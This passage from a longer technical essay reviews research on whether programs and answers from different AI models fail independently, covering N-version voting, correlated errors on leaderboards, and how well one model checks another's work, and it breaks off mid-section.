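A second author is most likely to expose mistakes about how to compute something. Four of Knight and Leveson's students compared cosines instead of angles and lost precision near 180 degrees. An author who only has to specify that the angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount has no reason to mention cosines. If the check compares the angles themselves, it can expose the fault in all four programs, no matter how many programmers would make the same mistake.

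Mistakes about what the requirement means are different, because the second author has to interpret it too. How often a second reading helps depends on how evenly readers split between interpretations of the wording. The table assumes one possible misreading and two authors who read independently.

| Readers who misread the phrase | Two authors disagree | Both authors are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% |
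| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 18% | 81% |

An obviously vague phrase may split readers evenly, which gives a second author an even chance of exposing the problem by reading it differently. A phrase that seems clear but misleads nearly everyone is much more dangerous. If nine in ten readers misread it, two authors will disagree as rarely as if only one in ten did, and most pairs will agree on the wrong rule.

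During the development of NASA's space shuttle, separate companies wrote a backup flight program, which helped uncover numerous faults in both the requirements and the software. However, Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe contained common faults.

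## The experiment repeated with programs written by AI models

AI models have made it cheap to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment. Ron and colleagues gave the original requirement, word for word, to 23 models and asked each to write one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, 69 in all. The models worked in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Like the students in the original experiment, they received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs and a function that compares numbers to six significant digits. The prompt suggested no algorithm, and each combination of harness, model and language got one attempt.

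Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Of the rest, twelve did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong output. The models had no chance to repair a rejected program, as The Shape of Code points out. The 48 versions that passed then ran on the same million random inputs. Ron and colleagues counted failures as Knight and Leveson had, against a new reference program.

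| | Students, 1986 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

The AI versions did not fail independently either, but they look less dependent than the students' versions. They had 3.7 times the expected number of coincident failures, compared with ten times for the students'.

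### One fault in 18 programs

That impression is misleading because the test counts an input only once, whether two or twenty versions fail on it. The published totals and the number of pairs with identical failures are consistent with the following breakdown of the 21 faulty versions.

| Versions | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 16 | 419, on the same inputs for all 16 |
| 1 | about 970, including those 419 |
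| 1 | 10,469, including those 419 |
| 2 | 10, on the same inputs for both |
| 1 | about 435, shared with no other version |

Eighteen of the 48 AI versions failed on the same 419 inputs. In the 1986 experiment, no set of similar faults affected more than four of the 27 versions. An average pair of AI versions failed together on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with 0.1 in a million expected if failures were independent. For the students' versions, the figures were 13 and 0.36. A typical AI version was therefore more reliable than a typical student's, but a typical pair of AI versions was more likely to fail together.

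The ratio of 3.7 is also low because one very bad version raises the expected count. Without that version, about 31 coincident failures would be expected, but all 429 would still occur, which is 14 times as many.

The fault behind the 419 inputs concerns two of the 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points, separated by a set number of other points, fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest that contains all three points. Many versions computed the circumcircle instead, which passes through all three. The circumcircle is larger if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees; otherwise the two circles are the same. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle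 wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

The fault caused only 419 failures in a million, although triangles like this are common. Error masking probably hides it most of the time, because other sets of points in the list meet the condition anyway.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the requirement, but that doesn't explain the circle fault. Whether three given points fit inside a circle of a given radius has only one answer, and these programs got the geometry wrong, as some of the students did with points in a straight line. A specification that only requires some circle of that radius to contain the points could expose the fault in all 18 versions, much as a specification about angles could have exposed the students' cosine fault.

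The requirement is ambiguous about which angle to measure. One condition depends on whether three points form an angle that differs from 180 degrees (π radians) by more than a given amount ε. A program can measure the interior angle, which is at most π, and test whether it is less than π − ε. Or it can measure the angle on the other side, which is 2π minus the interior angle, and test whether that is greater than π + ε. The two tests always agree in exact arithmetic, but the supplied function's rounding can make them disagree.

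Suppose that ε is 2.5 and the interior angle is 0.641592. The first test compares this angle with π − 2.5, which rounds to 0.641593, so the angle is smaller. The second test compares the other angle, 5.641593, with π + 2.5. Both round to 5.64159, so they count as equal. The reference program uses the interior angle, and programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro that used the other angle were counted as wrong. These are probably the two versions that failed on the same ten inputs. If so, the ambiguity explains only a tiny share of the failures.

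### How much the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 versions and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for one version to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of the improvement comes from outvoting one program. The version with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 (10,469 / 48) of the single-version average of 387 failures, or 56%. Without it, the average would be 173 for a single version and 123 for a trio, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of three.

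On average, 230 of a single version's 387 failures occur on inputs that every other version handles correctly, and voting corrects all of these. The other 157 come almost entirely from the circle fault, and voting reduces them only to 131. If the versions had failed independently, a trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million.

In 5,406 trios (31%), at least two members were among the 18 versions that share the circle fault, so the trio lost the vote on the same 419 inputs however good its third member was. Another 46 trios failed on ten inputs because they contained both of the versions that fail on those inputs. The remaining 11,844 trios never failed, because no other failures overlap.

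In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the estimated difficulty of those 419 inputs is 18/48, or 0.375. Because this is below 0.5, adding versions to a vote makes it fail less often, but the improvement is slow. A vote among five versions would still fail on an average of 111 inputs in a million. A vote among all 48 would never fail, because 18 is not a majority. If seven more of the 48 had made the same mistake, that vote would fail on all 419 inputs.

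Using one of the best programs would have been simpler than using a trio. All 11 admitted versions from Codex, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 models, handled the million inputs without a failure, so no trio could improve on them. But a developer could know this only after testing them against a trusted reference program. Each combination was also tried only once, so it is unknown whether a second program from the same model would have been as good.

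Comparing pairs of versions shows how much a different language or harness helped. The last column counts pairs in which both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

| Versions in the pair have | Pairs | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| the same language | 367 | 40 (11%) |
| different languages | 761 | 81 (11%) |
| the same harness | 221 | 34 (15%) |
| different harnesses | 907 | 87 (10%) |

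Changing the language made no difference. Changing the harness, which usually also meant changing the company behind the model, seems to have helped somewhat, though most of that difference arises because no Codex version failed. Among the other four harnesses, the shares are 20% for the same harness and 17% for different ones.

### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

When an experiment tests only one requirement, a single common mistake can decide the result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 12 models for programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. For each problem, they tried three prompts, in which they stated only the task, told the model to reason step by step, or asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination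 gives about 200,000 programs.

The researchers started with 1,651 problems. They used earlier AI-written programs to remove problems that were too easy or too hard, and also dropped those with short solutions. Each remaining problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge-case tests, for inputs such as the largest values allowed. Expected outputs came from programs written by people. Of the AI programs, 41% failed a screening on three basic tests, 19% passed the screening but failed at least one other test, and 40% passed every test.

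Voting raised average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (If all the screened programs are pooled, only about 68% passed every test, so the 0.88 must depend on how the average weights the problems.)

To judge such gains, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as

(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

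For example, suppose that single programs solve 80% of problems and that voting would raise this to 90% if failures were independent. If voting actually raises it to 84%, redundancy effectiveness is 4/10, or 0.4.

The expected figure is calculated from the number of tests each program fails. Suppose three programs each fail three of 30 tests, so none of them solves the problem alone. If failures occurred at random, a majority would pass any given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and all 30 tests with probability 0.972³⁰ = 0.43. If no two programs fail the same test, the vote solves the problem, and effectiveness is 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Effectiveness is zero if all three fail the same three tests, because the vote then fails them too.

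Overall, redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 with three versions and 0.44 with five. It depended mostly on whether the versions came from the same model.

| | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

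The rows do not hold everything else constant. Three versions with the same kind of prompt usually come from different models. Three drawn at random from the same model all have the same kind of prompt only about one time in nine, and the same language about one time in 25. A developer who keeps the model and changes nearly everything else therefore gets 0.27, which rises to 0.44 if the model changes too.

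Part of that increase may come from outvoting weak models. A trio of two perfect programs and a faulty one has an effectiveness of 1, whatever the fault is, and mixing strong and weak models produces more of these trios. Nogueira and colleagues say their measure controls for the quality of the programs, but it does not separate this benefit from the benefit of combining equally good models that make different mistakes.

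For all 12 models, adding programs from other models worked better than adding more from the same model, but the results depended heavily on which models were combined. With three versions, the combination of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.59, the highest of any pair. Voting among five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, was less reliable than using one of their programs alone.

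### Edge cases and hidden common faults

Nogueira and colleagues also scored how far each pair's joint failures exceeded chance. If two programs fail independently, one on F₁ of T tests and the other on F₂, they should fail F₁F₂/T tests together. The score is the excess over this number, divided by its standard deviation. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, and the excess was statistically significant for 66% and 72% of pairs, respectively.

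Most of the rise in the score from 2.04 to 3.39 comes from the number of tests, which was about twice as high for edge cases. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1) on T tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.6. Dividing the scores by these maximums gives correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so edge cases still make programs fail together more.

Using a different model lowered the average score by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases, while using a different kind of prompt lowered it by only 0.03 on ordinary tests. For GPT-OSS, one of the strongest models, the edge-case reduction from using a different model was 1.47. Programs from strong models failed in ways that those from weaker models did not, but several programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

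To explain the scores, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, a program had to decide whether values on a grid were connected. Although the 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem failed in 16 different patterns, most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values lay. Two models wrote half of the 34 programs.

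In another problem, 254 programs repeated a step K times instead of calculating the answer directly, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

In the grid problem, one misconception caused failures on different inputs. This is the reverse of what Brilliant and colleagues found in the students' programs, where different faults caused failures on the same inputs. Voting could still correct some of the grid failures because they occurred on different inputs, but a small change in the inputs might make them coincide.

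No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. Programs from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for programs from GPT-OSS alone. When one model is clearly better, adding a weaker one to the vote can lower reliability.

A weaker model may solve problems that the best one misses. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small models try to fix 525 bugs in Java projects. The best model fixed 112 of them, but at least one of the ten fixed 205. The difficulty is picking a correct fix from the candidates. When the researchers kept, for each bug, the ten candidates whose code most resembled the others, those ten included a correct fix for only 25 bugs. When they kept ten that differed as much as possible, the number rose to 164.

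The paper calls the first result a "popularity trap". This result is weak evidence about voting because it concerns similar text, not matching outputs, and the most similar candidates may be near-copies from one model. The figure of 205 is more relevant because it suggests that a second model helps more when a reliable check can identify a correct program than when the only option is to vote on the outputs.

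### AI programs paired with human ones

Almeida and colleagues studied 1-out-of-2 systems using 14 models and three problems from an online judge, a website that automatically tests submitted programs. For each problem, they requested 24,800 programs from the models, in C, C++, Java and Pascal, and compared them with thousands of programs that people had submitted before AI models were in use. They left out programs that passed no tests.

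Gain is the average failure rate of one program divided by that of a pair. Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs step by step to see how the gain changes as programs improve. The table shows the gain at one failure rate for each problem, and the last column shows what the gain would be if failures were independent.

| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Human–human | AI–AI | AI–human | If independent |
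|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | not given | 100,000 |

On the first two problems, pairing an AI-written program with a human-written one worked better than pairing two of the same kind. Pairs of AI-written programs did much better than pairs of human-written ones on 3n+1, but worse on the other two problems.

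Even programs with identical faults can produce gains this large. Suppose one program in 100 is faulty, and every faulty program fails on the same five of 5,000 tests. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. Two programs fail together only if both are faulty, so the rate for a pair is 0.01² × 0.001, or 1 in 10 million. The gain is 100-fold, even though the faults are all the same, because most programs have no fault. The gains of 119 and 212 for Factovisors are not far above this.

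The gains are much smaller when bad programs are not removed. Almeida and colleagues report them by temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the highest temperature, two AI programs failed together about 3.5 times less often than one failed alone on 3n+1, and 4.7 times less often on Factovisors. Both gains rose with temperature, though higher temperatures also produced fewer usable programs. Pairing an AI program with a human one gave gains of about 2.3 on 3n+1 and 15 on Factovisors, regardless of temperature.

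On Factors and Factorials, pairing two AI programs gave a gain of only about 1.15. Almost every test was hard for the AI programs, including those from commercial models, whereas most human programs passed. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models missed a constraint such as the exact layout of the output. Adding a second AI program does little to protect against such a mistake, but pairing an AI program with a human one gave a gain of about 8.

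The 3n+1 problem shows how a shared misreading can make programs fail on the same inputs. The input is two numbers, i and j, and the task is to find the longest of certain sequences that start from a number between them. Human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. The tests covered i from 1 to 100 and j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of them. Many programmers had evidently assumed that the smaller number comes first, though the problem doesn't specify the order.

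Programs from the open-weight models, which anyone can download, also often failed those 3,725 tests, but programs from the commercial models failed them only about 2.5% of the time. The commercial models may have read the problem more carefully, or they may have learned about the trap from years of online discussion of these problems. In the second case, part of the AI–human gain on 3n+1 comes from that discussion, which would not exist for a new requirement.

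Programming language had its largest effect in this experiment. On the 3n+1 problem, at a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program gave a reliability gain of more than 44,000, over twice the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The corresponding pair of human-written programs gave a gain of 193. Almeida and colleagues conclude that programming languages change how a model builds its solution.

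The evidence for that is thin. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same two languages gave a gain of 349 for AI programs and 817 for human programs. At such low failure rates, only a few faulty programs remain, and they can change the ratio greatly. Only five of the 1,698 usable C++ programs that commercial models wrote for 3n+1 were faulty. In one case, pairing human programs with those from open-weight models gave a gain of 2.9 million, a figure that Almeida and colleagues call deceptive.

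### Rewriting a program is a different task

Some tools use AI models to produce new versions of existing code. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) asked one model, GPT-4o, to rewrite 30 short C functions in C or Go. A verifier then proved that about 170 of the 600 variants computed the same results as the originals. The variants are meant to guard against compiler bugs, which can turn correct code into a wrong program, and they exposed all three compiler bugs that the researchers tried. But if the original function granted the discount at 65, every verified variant would too, because the verifier rejects any that don't.

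Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, had several models rewrite parts of the software that keeps copies of a database or ledger consistent. They checked the results with tests instead of proofs, a looser check that leaves room for the new code to improve on the original. In a trial on three functions with known bugs, the rewritten code no longer had the bugs, although nobody had told the models about them. They did not measure whether the new versions failed independently, and they call it an open question whether different models can write code with no common faults.

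### Comparing a new model, language and prompt

The three large studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Ron and colleagues | Nogueira and colleagues | Almeida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | the 1986 requirement | 224 contest problems of medium difficulty | three contest problems from earlier diversity research |
| Models | 23, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 12, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and several small open models |
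| Programs per model and language | one | 15 for each problem | up to 500 for each problem |
| System | vote of three | vote of three or five | pair that fails only if both fail |
| Measure of gain | failures before and after voting | share of the gain expected under independence | one program's failure rate divided by a pair's |

The measures can make similar results look very different. A single version from Ron and colleagues failed on 387 inputs in a million and a pair on 57, so the ratio for pairs would be about 7. Van der Meulen's human-written programs improved about 100-fold, but he studied reliable programs for many small problems.

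The choice of problems also affects the results. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most models solved and problems that most models failed. This kept the problems on which programs are sometimes wrong, so their reliability figures do not describe everyday programming. The requirement Ron and colleagues used is prone to error masking, which can make failures coincide.

All of the problems had been public for years when the models wrote their programs, and the launch interceptor requirement had been public since the 1980s. Nogueira and colleagues argue that memory cannot explain the shared failures, because a memorised solution would be correct and they compared only faulty programs. But models can learn a popular wrong solution, and the circumcircle may be an example. Familiarity with a problem can therefore reduce the number of failures while making the remaining ones more alike.

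Nogueira and colleagues provide the best evidence on the value of a second model, because they compared same-model and mixed sets directly over many problems. Using a second model helped more than any other change, but mixed sets still achieved less than half the gain expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues' results are consistent with a small benefit, since the circle fault appeared in programs from several companies' models. Almeida and colleagues did not separate same-model pairs from mixed pairs, so their gains for AI–AI pairs don't show how much a second model helps. Their results do suggest that pairing an AI program with a human-written one helps more than pairing it with another AI program, at least on two of the three problems.

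Using a different language has a less dependable effect. It had no effect on the launch interceptor problem, a modest effect across the 224 problems, and a large but inconsistent effect on the three judge problems.

Only Nogueira and colleagues varied the prompt, and this had the least effect. Even asking for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests the programs failed. Their prompts changed how the model was told to approach the task but not how the task was stated. None of the three studies reworded the requirement, for instance by writing "aged 66 or more" instead of "over 65". Rewording of this kind might prevent a shared misreading.

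## How often different AI models give the same wrong answer

In the experiments with AI-written programs, changing the model usually helped more than changing the language or the prompt, but each large study covered only 12 to 23 models. Leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions, cover hundreds. Most of these questions are multiple-choice, so the results show how often models share a mistaken belief or faulty reasoning, but don't directly measure how often their programs share a fault.

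### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models on two leaderboards. For each pair, it took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, usually 10 | 4 |
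| Same wrong option if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong option, observed average | 42.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair.

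The percentages in the table are the share of coincident failures in which both models give the same wrong answer, not how often two models fail together. This share matters because a voter can treat two different wrong answers as a sign of failure.

Random choice is a low baseline for agreement because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Suppose that three-quarters of the models that miss a question pick the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that choose independently then agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the HELM figure. Eckhardt and Lee make the same argument about difficult inputs. Agreement of 60% therefore doesn't prove that the models have anything in common besides the questions, but whatever its cause, it is just as dangerous for a user who takes agreement as a sign of correctness.

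Kim and colleagues also estimated the effect of each characteristic of a model pair while holding the others fixed. Having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with architecture information.

When two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if both are more accurate overall, and this effect is larger on HELM than on Hugging Face. By the published estimates for HELM, two models from different developers give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both get wrong if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and to 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. On Hugging Face, the figures are 45% and 39%.

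Some pairs of models often gave the same wrong answers for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

### Allowing for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

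CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two models with the same accuracies would reach if they made their errors independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options. If each is right on 90% of four-option questions, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1²/3 = 81.3% of them. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a CAPA of 0.46. For two models that are right only half the time, expected agreement is 33.3%, and the same observed agreement gives 0.85. (The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a model leaning 51 to 49 one way counts as close to one leaning 51 to 49 the other way.)

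Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves (average correlation 0.84), partly because models similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

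They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend appeared in two sets of hard questions and within their individual categories.

### When the answer key is wrong

Pairwise similarity between models does not determine how well a larger group will do. For example, models A, B and C could answer four yes/no questions with either of two patterns of errors.

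| Question | Wrong in the first pattern | Wrong in the second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

In both patterns, each model gets two questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on one question. But a majority vote gets three questions wrong in the first pattern and only one in the second. A perfect method of choosing among the three answers would get every question right in the first pattern, but no such method could get question 1 right in the second.

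Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and counted the questions that every model missed. In the June version of the paper, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

A September correction on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew that result. All 17 cases were evaluation errors. Sixteen came from defective grading; for example, no response could match the reference answer "864 inches²". The other came from a truncated answer. The corrected count is zero, and the best model's score rises from 83.6% to 98.8%.

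The June version had also reported that every model failed on 10 of 79 science questions after Chen removed the multiple-choice options. Most of those ten made no sense without their options, and at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 well-posed questions. The only remaining question that every model failed is one of 124 from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and raters judged it ambiguous.

Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors in the leaderboard surveys. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models make their real errors independently and at random. If each model is truly right 95% of the time, they will appear to agree on about 87% of their joint "errors", because most of these are correct answers that the key marks wrong. If each is right half the time, they will appear to agree on about 34%. So a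 few mistakes in the key can make strong models appear to share wrong answers far more often than weak ones.

Chen also compared 15 models on MMLU-Pro. Errors correlated only slightly more between models from the same provider (0.40) than between models from different providers (0.38). A vote among three models was, on average, 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. But among six models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

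### Checkers from the same family and from others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They compared how models checked (accepted or rejected) their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as a larger and a smaller Llama), and those of models in other families.

They measure benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The accepted answers are then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 82% correct, a gain of 22 points. If the checker shares more of the solver's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

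Checkers from other model families gave the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. The more the checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Gains were also higher for mathematics and puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking a solution can be much easier than finding it, than for factual questions, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. The specification for sorting resembles the puzzles in this respect, while the discount rule is closer to the factual questions.

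In other experiments, it is hard to tell whether using a different model as the checker helps because it is different or because it is better at checking. In *PROVE* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images. The score is the chance that a checker rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. Self-checking scored 0.726, and checking by another model scored 0.821. But the other model was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while three weaker models scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the improvement probably came from replacing weak checkers with a strong one.

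*Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar effect in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the work of Claude, the weakest of the three, and Claude could not find the errors in the stronger models' work. Gemini's errors were the hardest to find for both GPT-5 and Gemini itself.

*Verification Mirage* (2026), which also used medical images, gives the clearest evidence that having a model check its own work has a separate effect. Six models checked answers from all six without being told which model had written each one. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was, how readily checkers accepted each model's errors, and differences between questions.

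*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied a task closer to software review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 64 of the errors (43%). One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%).

However, the single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and a mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair's reviews were also not independent, because they found 56 and 64 errors individually and independent reviews would have found about 96 together. The errors were counted by an automatic matcher, which may have undercounted Claude's because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the answer key was in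 Korean.

On code alone, Claude scored higher than any reviewer from another developer on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms. The study did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, but it suggests that the overall benefit of a second model may not apply equally to code.

Even a model checking its own answers can be useful if it works differently the second time. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this: comparing several attempts to find discrepancies, focusing on one claim, looking up a source or repeating a calculation, and following checklists based on earlier failures.

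### Possible causes

Models may share errors because they learned from much of the same text. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on mistakes directly. They use similar methods for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Some questions may also be hard or misleading for everyone. The surveys can only partly separate these causes.

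Difficult questions alone can make errors correlate. But Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Difficulty also doesn't explain the results of *Verification Mirage*, which accounted for differences between questions.

Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similarity in models post-trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues found that training Qwen models in reasoning made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but better at checking answers from other model families. This suggests that post-training can strengthen a model's own tendencies without making it more like every other model, though greater ability could also explain the improvement in checking other families.

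The effects of a shared developer and a shared architecture in Kim and colleagues' data suggest that models make the same errors because of common origins. But models with a common origin usually share training text and methods, and sometimes weights, so these effects don't show which of those is responsible. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models' errors differ.

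Comparing only models from different developers makes it less likely that one is a modified copy of the other, but a developer can still train on a competitor's outputs. Separating the effect of training on those outputs from the effect of shared training text would require training otherwise similar models on different data, which none of these studies did.

### Do stronger models share more errors?

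Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models make more similar errors. In a study of 224 programming problems, Nogueira et al. found that the failures of programs from stronger models were less similar to those of programs from other models. The studies compared different pairs of models, so these results may not conflict.

Goel and colleagues compared strong models with each other and weak models with each other. Nogueira and colleagues averaged each model's similarity to all the others, most of which were weaker than the best. The least similar pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash; 80% of GPT-OSS's screened programs passed every test, compared with 45% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

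The score also cannot be high when one program fails many more tests than the other. If a strong program fails two of ten tests and a weak one fails those two and six others, they score only 0.75, whereas two weak programs that fail the same eight tests score 3. A strong model can therefore appear to fail differently from a weak one even when the weak one shares all of its failures.

The studies also measure different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers were identical, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same test, whatever their outputs. Strong models can agree on a larger share of their joint errors than weak models do and still give identical wrong answers less often. For example, if two weak models are both wrong on 40% of questions and agree in half of those cases, they give the same wrong answer to 20% of questions. If two strong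 models are both wrong on 5% and agree in four-fifths of those cases, they give the same wrong answer to 4%.

The choice of model pairs and the choice of measure are enough to explain the apparent conflict, though the kind of task may also matter. A fairer test on code would compare strong models with each other, such as GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-v3.2, which did almost equally well. Ron and colleagues found the circle fault in 18 programs, which shows that recent models from several companies can share a programming mistake, but this is only one fault on one problem.

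### From multiple choice to code and specifications

A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, which its author may have chosen because they are tempting. Programs and specifications can be wrong in many more ways, so two of them are much less likely to contain the same error by chance.

Many answers can still share the same error. When Dai and colleagues asked one model for 30 specifications of the same function, eight contained the same error and only five were correct.

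A wrong choice on a single multiple-choice question is also weak evidence of how programs fail together. A program has to handle many inputs, and two programs with different faults may fail on the same ones.

Agreement rates from multiple-choice tests understate the risk from weak specifications, because a weak specification can allow the code's wrong output without containing the same mistake. The rates are more informative about specifications that give one answer for every input, such as "65 and over", because these miss a fault only if they give the same wrong answer as the code on the inputs where it fails.

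The results on checkers also apply only partly to independently generated specifications. A model that reviews an answer may be more likely to accept it if it resembles what the model would have written. A model that writes a specification from the requirement alone avoids this bias because it never sees the code, but it can still misread the requirement in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

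## Specifications written by a model that has seen the code

A model that sees the code before writing the specification can copy the programmer's mistake, even if it would have interpreted the requirement correctly on its own. Suppose a shop offers a discount to customers "over 65", and the programmer mistakenly writes `age >= 65`. A model given only the requirement might specify `age > 65`, but one that also sees the code may treat it as evidence of what the shop meant and specify `age >= 65`. The code then passes the check because the specification contains the same mistake.

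Using a different model for the specification doesn't prevent this, because any model can pick up the mistake from the code. If each writer independently has a one in ten chance of misreading the phrase, the check misses one faulty program in ten. If the second writer also copies the code's rule 30% of the time, the check misses 37% of faulty programs (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1).

### A fault and the specification copied from it

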